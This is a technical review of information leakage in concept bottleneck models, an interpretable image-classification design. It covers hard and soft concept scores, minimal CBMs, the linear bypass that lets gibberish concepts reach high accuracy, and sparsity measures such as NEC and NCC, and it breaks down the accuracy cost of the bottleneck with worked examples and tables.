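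When concept supervision is weak (small λ), the encoder can distort the concept scores with little increase in the training loss. Leakage fell as λ rose, but it levelled off above zero. On a version of the majority task, only three of five training runs passed 90% label accuracy at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50. On 3dshapes, a dataset of rendered objects, leakage rose again at high λ.

**Over-expressive concept scores.** The annotations were binary, but the models used probabilities or logits. On the same dataset, logit models could not reach leakage as low as probability models could. Logits spread out small differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. For example, the probabilities 0.999 and 0.990 are nearly equal, but their logits are 6.9 and 4.6.

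**An incomplete concept set.** Parisini and colleagues removed between a third and four fifths of the concepts from each dataset. Label predictors trained on the true values of the remaining concepts were between 66% and 84% accurate, down from about 100%. CBMs leaked more when concepts were missing in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and λ. At low λ, removing concepts barely reduced their accuracy, because label information leaked through the scores made up for the missing concepts.

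**A misspecified label predictor.** Leakage can occur even if the concepts determine the label, because the label predictor may be too simple to compute the label from them. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of c₁ and c₂ is present. A linear predictor that uses the true concept values can be right in at most three of the four cases. But if the encoder gives each present concept a score of 0.9 when the label is 1 and 0.6 when it is 0, and each absent concept 0.4 when the label is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0, the two scores add up to 1.3 when exactly one concept is present, 1.2 when both are, and 0.2 when neither is. A linear predictor with a threshold of 1.25 is then always right, because the encoder has already put information about the label into the scores.

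Parisini and colleagues tested this cause by adding products of concepts to the labelling rules of the three synthetic datasets while keeping the label predictor linear. Leakage increased in 7 of 9 combinations of dataset and λ. One dataset is a doubtful test, though, because a linear predictor can reproduce its new rule exactly. As printed, the rule is equivalent to requiring c₃ and at least one of c₁ and c₂, which can be written as 2c₃ + c₁ + c₂ > 2.5. But the reported accuracy of a linear predictor on the true concepts is only 68.7%, so either the formula or the figure may be wrong.

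Missing concepts and an overly simple label predictor produce similar symptoms. To tell them apart, Parisini and colleagues suggest training increasingly flexible label predictors on the true concepts. If accuracy improves, the original predictor was too simple. If even a very flexible predictor does badly, concepts are probably missing.

### Can hard concepts leak?

Rounding the scores is the simplest remedy. In the coin example, 0.9 and 0.6 both become 1, and the information about c₃ disappears. In general, a binary score that always equals the true concept can't carry any information beyond that concept.

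A hard concept score can leak label information only when it is wrong. Suppose the encoder outputs the majority in place of c₁. This output matches c₁ 75% of the time, and a label predictor that copies it is always right. Independent training makes this unlikely because the encoder and label predictor can't adapt to each other. Parisini and colleagues therefore consider independently trained hard CBMs free of leakage by definition.

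Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident about hard concepts. They took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and created meaningless concepts by cutting the space of pixel values with random hyperplanes. Each concept was simply which side of a hyperplane an image fell on. They then predicted whether the digit was even:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
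|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Hard concepts carry more information here than their arbitrary definitions suggest. But which side of a hyperplane an image falls on is a fact about the image, so most of this information is in the true concept values and isn't strictly leakage. A correct rounded score contains only the value of its concept, but the concept can still be meaningless.

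Rounding also discards real uncertainty about whether a concept is present. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, all the points with label 0 lie where it is impossible to tell whether the concept is present. Accuracy was 51.9% with hard scores and 99.7% with soft ones. As a compromise, Lockhart and colleagues run the encoder many times with different neurons randomly switched off, round each result and average the rounded scores. This raised accuracy to 95.2%. On the odd/even task and the four-cluster dataset, where high accuracy could only come from leakage, accuracy stayed near 50%. But the method doesn't always recover useful uncertainty. On a dataset where only some points were ambiguous, it reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 99.5% for soft scores.

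The difference in accuracy between soft and hard scores can also help diagnose poorly chosen concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues describe a shop where people buy acidic grapefruit and small apples. The concepts "is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" don't predict what sells. If their soft scores do, an expert might look for better concepts, such as "acidic grapefruit" and "small apple".

### Predicting concepts one after another

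In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez try to make hard CBMs as accurate as soft ones. They attribute the usual accuracy gap to an insufficient concept set and an inflexible concept predictor. To address the first problem, they add a side channel that gives the label predictor information the concepts lack. To address the second, they change how the encoder predicts concepts.

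A standard encoder predicts each concept separately. Suppose an animal in a blurred photograph has either fur or scales, with equal probability, so the encoder gives each concept a probability of 0.5. Havasi and colleagues' hard model draws random 0/1 values from these probabilities, makes a prediction for each draw, and averages the results. If it draws the two concepts independently, half of the draws will describe an animal with both fur and scales or with neither. The label predictor was trained on true concepts, which never include these combinations. Unlike this hard predictor, a soft label predictor receives the probabilities themselves, so it can learn what a pair of 0.5s means.

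Their autoregressive encoder predicts the concepts in sequence, using the image and the values already drawn for earlier concepts:

p(c₁, …, cₖ | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

If the model draws "fur", it can give "scales" a probability close to 0. When a person intervenes to confirm that the animal has scales, the model gives less weight to draws that include fur, so one correction can improve the values of other concepts.

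These are the results for CUB with all 112 concepts. Concept accuracy here is the percentage of images for which all 112 are predicted correctly. If each concept were right 94% of the time and the errors were independent, all of them would be right for only 0.1% of images.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
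| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model comes within 1 point of the best soft model at identifying species. Correcting its concepts improves its predictions, but corrections make the sequential and joint soft models worse. On a second task, predicting a 16-level hospital warning score from vital signs, it reaches 48.5%, compared with 48.0% for the best soft models.

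Leakage can't fully explain the low concept accuracy of the soft models, although Havasi and colleagues attribute it to leakage. The encoders of the independent soft model and the ordinary hard model are both trained only on concept annotations, yet their concept accuracies on CUB differ by 20 points. Training time may contribute to the difference, since the soft models trained for 60 epochs (passes through the data) and the hard model for 150. The label predictors also differ: the soft models use a linear layer, and the hard model uses a two-layer network.

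The large gain from autoregressive prediction may also be partly due to CUB's concept labels, which are set by majority vote across each species. Once the model has predicted enough concepts to identify the species, it can infer the rest without using the image. That would explain why the percentage of images with all concepts right (81.4%) almost equals the percentage with the right species (81.7%). On the hospital task, the autoregressive encoder raised concept accuracy only from 38.7% to 41.0%.

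The method increases computing time more than it reduces accuracy. Each epoch takes about seven times as long as a soft model's on the hospital data and 1.6 times as long on CUB, where the model needs 200 epochs. Autoregressive prediction also can't supply a missing concept, so its accuracy on the coin task would still be limited to 75%.

### Confining leakage to part of a decision tree

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* shows where leakage occurs and restricts it to those cases instead of removing it. The method first trains a decision tree to predict the label from true concept values. Each path through the tree is a series of yes/no questions about concepts and ends in a leaf that gives the prediction.

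Next, the method tries to extend each leaf with a smaller tree. This tree can use the encoder's soft probabilities for concepts already used on the path to that leaf, but only binary values for all other concepts. Both trees have the same minimum number of training examples per leaf, so if the smaller tree finds a useful split that the first one couldn't, the soft probabilities must have supplied the extra information.

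In the coin example, the first tree would have four leaves, one for each combination of c₁ and c₂. When the two coins agree, the label is certain and the leaf needs no extension. When c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 0, half of the labels are 0 and half are 1. The smaller tree can separate them by splitting on whether score₁ exceeds 0.75. When c₁ is 0 and c₂ is 1, it can use a threshold of 0.25. The finished tree is always right, and a user can see that half of its predictions rely on leakage.

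This keeps the accuracy that leakage provides, but the user still has to work out what the extra splits mean. In a sequentially trained model, the method adjusts the probabilities to match how often the concept is present, so a split at 0.75 at least separates confident detections from doubtful ones. In a jointly trained model, the probabilities may have little to do with confidence. A tree would show that the model depends on whether score₁ is 0.9 or 0.6, but it wouldn't show that this difference represents the third coin.

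### Making each score contain only its concept

Concept whitening tries to reduce leakage by removing correlations between a network's internal dimensions and aligning some of them with named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues tested it on the digits 1 to 6, with two dimensions aligned with "is a 1" and "is a 2". A small network could still identify a 1, a 2 or a 3 from any single dimension with over 95% accuracy. Each dimension was a grid of numbers rather than a single score, so it could hold a lot of other information. Uncorrelated quantities can also depend on each other, as x and x² do when x is distributed symmetrically around zero.

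*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the standard training loss causes leakage. The loss rewards a score zⱼ for containing enough information to predict its concept cⱼ, but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In statistical terms, it makes each score sufficient for its concept but not minimal. A single score could in principle encode the whole image in its decimal places and still satisfy the concept loss.

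Their minimal CBM adds a penalty on I(Zⱼ; X|Cⱼ), the information that the score contains about the image beyond the concept. Since this is hard to compute, they minimise an upper bound on it. They treat each score as a normal distribution centred on the encoder's output, and compare it with another normal distribution centred on a target that depends only on the concept. When both have the same variance, the penalty comes down to the squared distance between their centres. The training loss becomes

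L_label + β Σⱼ L_concept(zⱼ, cⱼ) + γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

where the target tⱼ is 3 if a binary concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The developer chooses β and γ. In the coin example, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 correspond to logits of 2.2 and 0.4. Their squared distances from 3 are 0.6 and 6.7, so the penalty pushes both towards the same value. The model also adds random noise to each score, which helps to drown out any small differences that remain.

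To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left known factors out of the concept set. They then estimated what percentage of the uncertainty about those factors the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts removed. The table compares an ordinary CBM with a minimal one at the highest value of γ:

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
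| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday images) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, the penalty removed all measurable leakage, and accuracy fell sharply. Autoregressive hard CBMs had similarly low accuracy, at 24.2% and 29.7%. Since two different remedies give nearly the same result, these figures are probably close to the highest accuracies achievable from the named concepts alone, and most of the ordinary CBM's performance probably came from leakage.

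The penalty worked much less well on natural images. On CIFAR-10, leakage hardly changed, even though accuracy fell by 3 points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely on datasets with a lot of variation, and suggest that removing it depends on the backbone's capacity.

They also tested for leakage of left-out factors that don't help predict the label, such as orientation in Shapes3D. The ordinary CBM's scores reduced the uncertainty about orientation by 21%. This fits Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that scores pick up information even when the label loss doesn't reward it. The minimal CBM eliminated this kind of leakage at every value of γ they tried.

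A model can pass this leakage test and still leak the label. On Shapes3D, the label is the object's shape, which is visible in the image, and the left-out factors relevant to the label are the floor and wall colours. A score can therefore encode the shape directly while containing little information about the colours. At the lowest value of γ, measured leakage was only 2.5%, but accuracy was 100%, far above what the concepts seem to support. At the middle value, leakage was 0.2% and accuracy dropped to 32.2%.

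On CIFAR-10 and CUB, correcting many concepts could make an ordinary CBM less accurate, whereas minimal CBMs improved. At the low and middle values of γ, minimal CBMs also responded better to corrections than hard CBMs did. On AwA2, where there was little leakage to begin with, the methods performed almost identically. At the lowest γ, the minimal CBM identified 78.3% of the birds on CUB, slightly more than the ordinary CBM's 77.6%, but its measured leakage was only slightly lower, at 3.4% compared with 3.8%.

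## Why can a model reach high accuracy with meaningless concepts?

In many VLM-based CBMs, a developer can replace every concept name with gibberish and lose very little accuracy. The backbone's features already contain enough information to predict the label, and a linear concept layer can pass it on whatever the concepts are. This can happen without the kind of leakage in the coin example, where the encoder gave the same concept different scores depending on the third coin.

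### Two linear layers make one

Let v be the feature vector that the backbone produces for an image, and let d be the number of features in it. A linear concept encoder multiplies v by a matrix W_c, which has one row for each of the k concepts, so the concept scores are W_c v. A linear label predictor multiplies those scores by a second matrix, W_f, which has one row for each class. The totals for the classes are therefore

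W_f (W_c v) = (W_f W_c) v

The product W_f W_c is a single matrix with one row per class and one column per feature. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the features, has the same form, W v. Adding constants to the scores or rescaling them makes no difference, because the label predictor can undo both.

A CBM of this kind can match any linear probe if W_c has full column rank, which means that different feature vectors always produce different scores. This requires at least as many concepts as features. The pseudo-inverse W_c⁺ then recovers the features from the scores, so W_c⁺ W_c v = v. Choosing W_f = W W_c⁺ gives W_f W_c v = W v, which is the probe's output, regardless of what the concepts mean.

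Suppose there are two features, v₁ and v₂, and three concepts with arbitrary names. The rows of W_c are (1, 1) for "fifth", (1, −1) for "record" and (2, 0) for "handle", so the scores are v₁ + v₂, v₁ − v₂ and 2v₁. A linear probe for one class computes 3v₁ + v₂. The label predictor can copy it with the weights (2, 1, 0):

2(v₁ + v₂) + 1(v₁ − v₂) + 0(2v₁) = 3v₁ + v₂

An image with the features 0.5 and 0.2 scores 0.7 on "fifth", 0.3 on "record" and 1.0 on "handle", and its total is 1.7. The model's explanation attributes 1.4 of the total to "fifth" and 0.3 to "record". But the weights (1, 0, 1) would produce the same total as the model's own weights for every possible image, and the explanation would then be 0.7 from "fifth" and 1.0 from "handle". When there are more concepts than features, many different explanations fit the same predictions.

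The two layers also multiply into one when the concepts are good, and this doesn't make the concept scores less accurate. If a row of W_c detects black wings, its score is still as accurate as before. But because of the bypass, the model's high accuracy is no longer evidence that the concepts were well chosen.

### When the bypass is incomplete

A model with fewer concepts than features loses some information about the features. If "fifth" were the only concept, the label predictor could compute only multiples of v₁ + v₂, and 3v₁ + v₂ isn't one of them. The loss may not matter much, since a probe for ten classes uses at most ten directions in the feature space, and a short concept list might happen to cover most of them.

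Making W_f sparse also restricts the bypass. In the example, no single row is a multiple of (3, 1), so a label predictor limited to one nonzero weight can't reproduce the probe, but a predictor with two nonzero weights can.

The third limit applies when W_c is trained to match a VLM's scores, as in the label-free CBMs of Oikarinen and colleagues. CLIP's common ViT-B/32 version represents each image with 512 numbers, so its scores for any list of phrases can vary in at most 512 independent ways. If the backbone is a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, and W_c matches CLIP's scores closely, the rank of W_c is effectively at most 512, even with 5,000 concepts. The label predictor can then match only the probes that lie in the span of those 512 directions.

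### Gibberish and Roman law

Tapli and colleagues call the bypass the "linearity problem". They tested it on ImageNet100 with a ResNet-50 backbone and concept scores from the VLM SAIL. As concepts, they reused the Roman law terms and random strings from their test of the entropy metric, with 2,500 random strings of 5 to 14 letters each. Linear CBMs were more than 85% accurate with either set. In one example, the top concepts were "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle".

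A linear probe on the same features reached 91.3%, and a linear CBM with relevant concepts written by GPT-3 reached 88.0%. The CBMs didn't match the probe exactly, perhaps because of the rank limit or because their training penalised large weights. But the meaning of the concepts had little effect on the CBMs' accuracy.

### Does a non-linear encoder close the bypass?

As a remedy, Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, between two linear layers in the concept encoder, so that the encoder and label predictor no longer multiply into a single matrix. With the ReLU, accuracy on ImageNet100 was roughly 25 points lower with random strings as concepts than with relevant concepts. But the ReLU also lowered accuracy with relevant concepts, from 88.0% to 82.3%.

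Tapli and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the ReLU forces predictions to "genuinely pass through the concept space". The model in the random-string comparison, whose label predictor also learned to imitate the linear probe, was 85.5% accurate with relevant concepts. Its accuracy fell 25 points to about 60% with random strings, but guessing among 100 classes would be right only 1% of the time. They also say that researchers need to check these models further for leakage.

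The architecture doesn't rule out the bypass either. For any number a,

ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a

so two hidden neurons can pass any value through the layer unchanged. With twice as many hidden neurons as features, the new encoder can compute exactly the same scores as the linear one.

Whether it does so depends on training, and the training targets are themselves a problem. The encoder learns to reproduce SAIL's similarity scores, which are T u apart from a shift and a change of scale, where u is SAIL's normalised vector for the image and T contains the text vectors of the concepts. If the encoder reproduced them perfectly, the label predictor would compute W_f T u, which is a linear classifier on SAIL's image vector. Information would still bypass the concepts, but it would come from SAIL's features instead of the backbone's. Given enough distinct strings, gibberish would then work as well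 as real concepts.

This suggests that accuracy fell because the encoder imitated its targets imperfectly. The text vectors of random strings are probably very similar to one another, so the label predictor has to magnify small differences between their scores, which also magnifies the encoder's errors. The ReLU makes accuracy depend on the concept set, which is useful for comparing sets, but it doesn't necessarily make predictions depend on what the concepts mean. Mahinpei and colleagues had already found leakage in CBMs with non-linear encoders.

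### Random words and random weights

The gibberish result had precedents. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) compared GPT-3's descriptions of birds with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 concepts, the random phrases gave the same accuracy on CUB as GPT-3's descriptions, but their accuracy dropped sharply with 64.

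Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, explained this pattern with a theorem about a concept layer that nobody has trained at all. They fill W_c with random numbers from a normal distribution and ask how well a linear label predictor can reproduce a given linear function of the features, w·v + b. With the best possible label predictor, the average squared error E satisfies

E ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and E = 0 if k ≥ d

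where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound falls in a straight line as concepts are added and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features.

In the proof, the rows of W_c span a random k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional feature space, and on average that subspace contains a fraction k/d of the squared length of w. The label predictor can't reproduce the rest. In the two-feature example, w = (3, 1) has a squared length of 10. If the features are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the concept (1, 1) leaves an error of 2, and the concept (1, −1) leaves an error of 8. The average is 5, which is half of 10 and matches the theorem for one concept and two features.

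High accuracy usually requires far fewer than d concepts, because a classifier only has to rank the right class first. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) used random dictionary phrases as concepts to classify CIFAR-10 with CLIP's 512 features (d = 512). With 64 phrases, the bound still allows 87.5% of the maximum error, but the model was 89.8% accurate, compared with 94.6% for a linear probe. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 concepts, random phrases reached 72.8% accuracy, LaBo's concepts 72.9% and a linear probe 73.0%. When a model has more than d concepts, we can learn almost nothing about the concept set from its accuracy.

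### Counting the concepts behind each class

If meaningless concepts succeed because there are so many of them, one response is to limit how many the label predictor can use. Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing CBMs at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in W_f. For instance, the weights (2, 1, 0) give an NEC of 2. To reach a target NEC, they start with a training penalty strong enough to leave very few nonzero weights, gradually relax it until the NEC is close to the target, and then delete the smallest weights to match the target exactly.

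They recommend an NEC of 5 because a person can easily inspect five concepts. Showing only the top five concepts of a model that uses many more would be misleading. When they kept only the five largest weights per class on CUB, the predicted species changed for 49% of images in a label-free CBM and 81% in LaBo.

These are their accuracies (in %) at an NEC of 5. The "random" column is for an untrained concept layer, and VLG-CBM is their own model. LaBo works only with CLIP.

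| Dataset | Backbone | Random | Label-free CBM | LaBo | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.55 | 84.05 | 78.69 | 88.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 29.52 | 56.52 | 44.82 | 65.73 |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.04 | 52.88 | 24.27 | 59.74 |
| CUB | CLIP | 25.37 | 31.35 | 41.97 | 60.38 |
| CUB | ResNet-18 | 68.91 | 53.51 | – | 75.79 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41.49 | 60.30 | – | 73.15 |

With CLIP as the backbone, the limit works fairly well. Random concepts do much worse than the others, but they still reach 67.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far above the 10% expected from guessing.

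The ResNet-18 result on CUB is more worrying. With five random concepts per species, the model identifies 68.91% of the birds, 15 points more than the label-free CBM and only 8 points less than the original opaque network. The backbone had already been trained to identify the 200 species, so its features probably separate them well. The label predictor can also use a different five concepts for each species, from a pool of 512 random concepts. Its 1,000 nonzero weights across the 200 species are enough to use every concept in the pool, so a low NEC limits the concepts per class much more than it limits the model as a whole.

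The count can also be too strict when there are few classes. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out that an NEC of 5 leaves a three-class model with at most 15 concepts. That may be too few if one class includes very different images, such as peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field. They propose counting the concepts used in each prediction instead.

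Their version is called the number of contributing concepts (NCC). A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of its score times its weight. The NCC is the smallest number of concepts that together make up 95% of the total contribution, averaged over images and classes. If the contributions are 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4, the top three make up 90% and the top four 96%, so the count is 4. A model with a large concept vocabulary can still give short explanations.

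### Concepts that stand in for classes

Sparsity doesn't help if a single concept score can identify the class, and De Santis and colleagues found that this happens in VLG-CBM. That model gets its concept labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text prompts. A language model lists concepts for each class, and the detector searches the training images for them. VLG-CBM labels a concept as present if the detector finds it with a confidence above 0.15.

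To save computing time, the detector looks for a concept only in images of the classes for which the language model listed it. If "long orange bill" is listed for only one species, the training labels can mark it as present only for that species, even if other birds in the dataset have long orange bills. An encoder that learns these labels learns something close to a detector for the species. Srivastava and colleagues also checked the detector against CUB's human annotations. It found 97% of the attributes that were present, but about 28% of its detections were wrong.

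De Santis and colleagues replaced VLG-CBM's concepts with random words and kept the rest of the procedure. The model nearly matched the opaque network's accuracy on CUB with an NCC of about 1.5. When they had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random concepts, and real concepts did only slightly better than random words at low counts. Much of VLG-CBM's lead at an NEC of 5 may therefore come from how it labels concepts.

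Their own model takes its concepts from the patterns that a sparse autoencoder finds in the backbone's features. GPT-4.1 names each pattern and labels up to about 1,000 images for it, drawn from across the classes. With an NCC between 3 and 5, this model was clearly more accurate on CUB than versions with random words. With an NCC of about 10 or more, they performed similarly. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the NCC doesn't eliminate leakage, since models with random words are still much more accurate than chance.

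### Dividing the concepts among the nodes of a tree

Wang and Paschke's Concept Flow Model limits access to concepts through its structure. It sorts classes into a tree by clustering CLIP's average image vector for each class. Each internal node has its own small set of concepts and uses them only to choose between its branches. For a photograph of a cat, the first node might give "animal" a probability of 0.9, and a later node might give "cat" a probability of 0.8, given that the photograph shows an animal. The probability of "cat" is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Concepts at nodes off this path don't affect this probability.

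They argue that random concepts are much less useful in this arrangement. In a flat CBM, on the order of d random concepts are enough to keep the classes separable with high probability. In a tree with m internal nodes, each node needs on the order of d concepts of its own, so the tree needs on the order of m × d in total. The result assumes that a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly using the original image vectors, and that the concept vectors point in random directions.

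The factor of m comes from the design choice not to share concepts between nodes. If every node could use the same d random concepts, d would be enough for the whole tree. The claim that each node needs on the order of d concepts is also doubtful, because a node that only has to tell animals from vehicles may need far fewer.

The experiments on CIFAR-10 do show the expected pattern. These are the accuracies for random phrases in a flat CBM and in a tree with four internal nodes:

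| Total number of random phrases | Flat CBM | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.5% | 30.1% |
| 32 | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| 64 | 89.8% | 76.0% |
| 128 | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| 512 | 92.6% | 90.4% |

When each of the four nodes had its own 64 phrases (256 in total), the tree reached 88.9% accuracy, close to the flat model with 64 phrases. With the total fixed at 60 random phrases, adding nodes lowered accuracy, from 88.4% with one node to 54.1% with nine.

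The division lowered accuracy much less with real concepts. With 60 concepts, the four-node tree reached 91.6%, slightly more than the 90.9% of a flat model with LaBo's concepts. Replacing the concepts with random phrases lowered the tree's accuracy by 15 points and the flat model's by less than 2.

The protection was much weaker on ImageNet, where Wang and Paschke divided 1,000 concepts among five nodes, an average of 200 per node. Although this is well below CLIP's 512 features, the tree reached 69.6% accuracy with random phrases, compared with 72.9% with real concepts.

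A tree also can't ensure that the concepts on the path fit the image. One of Wang and Paschke's models correctly recognised a "clean and jerk", a weightlifting move, but its top concepts at the first node included "child-sized cleaning tool". Wang and Paschke suggest that the word "clean" in the class name may have caused this.

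## How much accuracy does the bottleneck cost, and what is given up to recover it?

Leakage and the linear bypass both make a CBM more accurate, so blocking them tends to widen the accuracy gap between an opaque model and a CBM built on the same backbone. In 2020 the gap looked small. Koh and colleagues' opaque network identified 82% to 83% of the birds in CUB, compared with about 80% for their jointly trained CBM and 76% for the other two training regimes. On the knee x-rays, their CBMs had slightly lower error than the opaque network. But the CBM that came closest to the opaque network on birds was the jointly trained one, in which the label loss can change the concept scores.

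Tapli and colleagues found larger gaps with a ResNet-50 backbone and concepts written by GPT-3:

| Dataset | Linear probe | CBM | Distilled CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 91.30% | 82.27% | 85.47% |
| Places365 | 47.33% | 33.64% | 35.44% |

Tapli and colleagues added a ReLU to the concept encoder of these CBMs to try to close the linear bypass. Without the ReLU, the distilled model (its training is explained below) reached 88.0% on ImageNet100, so the ReLU accounts for about 2.5 points of that model's 5.8-point gap.

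### Three parts of the gap

A CBM can be less accurate than an opaque model because its concept set lacks information, because its encoder gets concepts wrong, or because its label predictor is too simple. Separating these causes takes four accuracies. A_opaque is the accuracy of the opaque model, and A_CBM is that of the CBM. A_flexible is the accuracy of a very flexible predictor that uses the true concept values, and A_true is the accuracy of the CBM's own type of label predictor on those values. Then

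A_opaque − A_CBM = (A_opaque − A_flexible) + (A_flexible − A_true) + (A_true − A_CBM)

The first bracket measures the accuracy lost to missing information, the second the accuracy lost to using a simple label predictor, and the third the accuracy lost to errors in detecting concepts. Leakage distorts the third bracket because leaky scores can make up for detection errors, so the calculation works best with hard concepts.

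Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, report most of these accuracies for CUB and for AwA2, a dataset of 50 kinds of animals. They test each dataset with its usual concepts and with a reduced set. Their label predictors are linear, but this should cost nothing here. Both datasets assign the same concept values to every member of a class, and a linear layer can count how many concepts differ from a class's row of values and choose the class with the fewest differences. The second bracket is therefore close to zero, which leaves two parts (all figures are percentages or percentage points):

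| Dataset and number of concepts | Opaque | True concepts | Hard CBM | Gap | Missing information | Detection errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 | 68.6 | 100.0 | 69.6 | −1.0 | −31.4 | 30.4 |
| CUB, 22 | 64.8 | 84.9 | 47.9 | 16.9 | −20.1 | 37.0 |
| AwA2, 85 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 92.3 | 0.6 | −7.1 | 7.7 |
| AwA2, 9 | 92.5 | 76.2 | 68.2 | 24.3 | 16.3 | 8.0 |

With the usual concepts, the bottleneck barely reduces accuracy. With nine concepts on AwA2, missing information accounts for two thirds of the accuracy gap. The opaque network uses no concepts, yet its accuracy on CUB differs by 4 points between the two rows. Something else in the set-up must have changed, so differences of a few points mean little.

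The numbers for CUB are negative because the true concept values come from a vote across the whole species, so even 22 of them predict the species better than the opaque network does from the photograph. The calculation therefore attributes the whole gap to detection errors and none of it to missing concepts, yet removing 90 concepts lowered the hard CBM's accuracy by 22 points. With 112 concepts, the others can outweigh one wrong score, but with 22, one wrong score may be enough to change the predicted species. Because missing concepts make detection errors more harmful, the size of each part depends on the order of the comparisons. When the removed concepts are available, retraining with them is a more direct test of how much accuracy is lost without them.

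On the robots benchmark, the CBM with the twelve discovered concepts is initially about 10 points less accurate than the opaque network. Correcting its concept predictions recovers about 8 of those points, which suggests that they were lost to errors in detecting the concepts. A gap of about 2 points remains.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe a task where the concepts determine the label but a linear label predictor can't compute it. The input is a pair of handwritten digits, the concepts identify each digit, and the label is their sum. The predictor gives a separate yes/no answer for each possible sum. To recognise a sum of 9, it would have to accept 0 + 9 and 1 + 8 but reject 0 + 8 and 1 + 9. A linear predictor scores each pair by adding one number for each digit, so the two pairs it should accept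 have the same total score as the two it should reject, and at least one of the four answers must be wrong.

This limit comes from the yes/no answers, not from linearity alone. A predictor that picks the highest-scoring sum can give each candidate sum s the score 2s(a + b) − s², where a and b are the digits. This score is linear in the concepts and highest when s = a + b. A small change to the output can therefore remove a gap that looks like a limit of interpretable predictors.

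### Learning from the linear probe

Distillation tries to recover accuracy without giving the label predictor any new inputs. Tapli and colleagues first train a linear probe on the backbone's features. For a photograph of a raven, the probe might give "raven" a probability of 0.6 and "crow" 0.35, whereas the training label only identifies the bird as a raven. The CBM's label predictor then learns from both. In its standard form, the loss is

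α [ cross-entropy with the label + penalties on large weights ] + β T² KL(q ‖ p)

where q and p are the class probabilities of the probe and the CBM, and KL measures how far p is from q. Both models divide their totals by the temperature T before the softmax, which raises the probabilities of less likely classes. (The formula that Tapli and colleagues print omits the softmax and has the opposite sign.) They use T = 2 for ImageNet100 and Places365.

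Distillation recovered 3.2 of the 9.0 points of lost accuracy on ImageNet100 and 1.8 of 13.7 on Places365. This modest gain may not come from better use of the concepts. The concept encoder has finished training by this stage, so distillation can only change how the label predictor weights the concept scores. The probe's probabilities may depend on features that no concept describes, such as snow behind the raven. If the score for "black plumage" also carries some information about the snow, imitating the probe makes the label predictor more likely to use that information.

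Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that their distilled models need further checks for leakage. One check would be to distil the probe into CBMs with gibberish concepts. If accuracy rises as much as it does with relevant concepts, the gain doesn't depend on what the concepts mean.

### Adding a path around the concepts

Other designs add a side channel. They differ in where the extra information enters and in what happens to it when someone corrects a concept.

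A hybrid CBM adds unlabeled units to the concept layer. Mahinpei and colleagues tested one with a single extra unit. The encoder outputs the concept scores ĉ and the values r of the unlabeled units, and the model predicts f(ĉ, r). When a person corrects a concept, r keeps the value that the encoder computed from the image.

An extra unit can make up for a wrong concept score, but it can also cancel the effect of correcting one. In the earlier raven example, the raven's total exceeded the crow's by 2 × size − 1. Suppose an extra unit adds r to this difference. With a size score of 0.20 and r = 0.9, the difference is 0.3, and the model correctly predicts "raven" despite the wrong size score. If r is −1.5 instead, the difference is −2.1, and the model predicts "crow". Correcting the size score to 1 raises the difference only to −0.5, so the model still predicts "crow".

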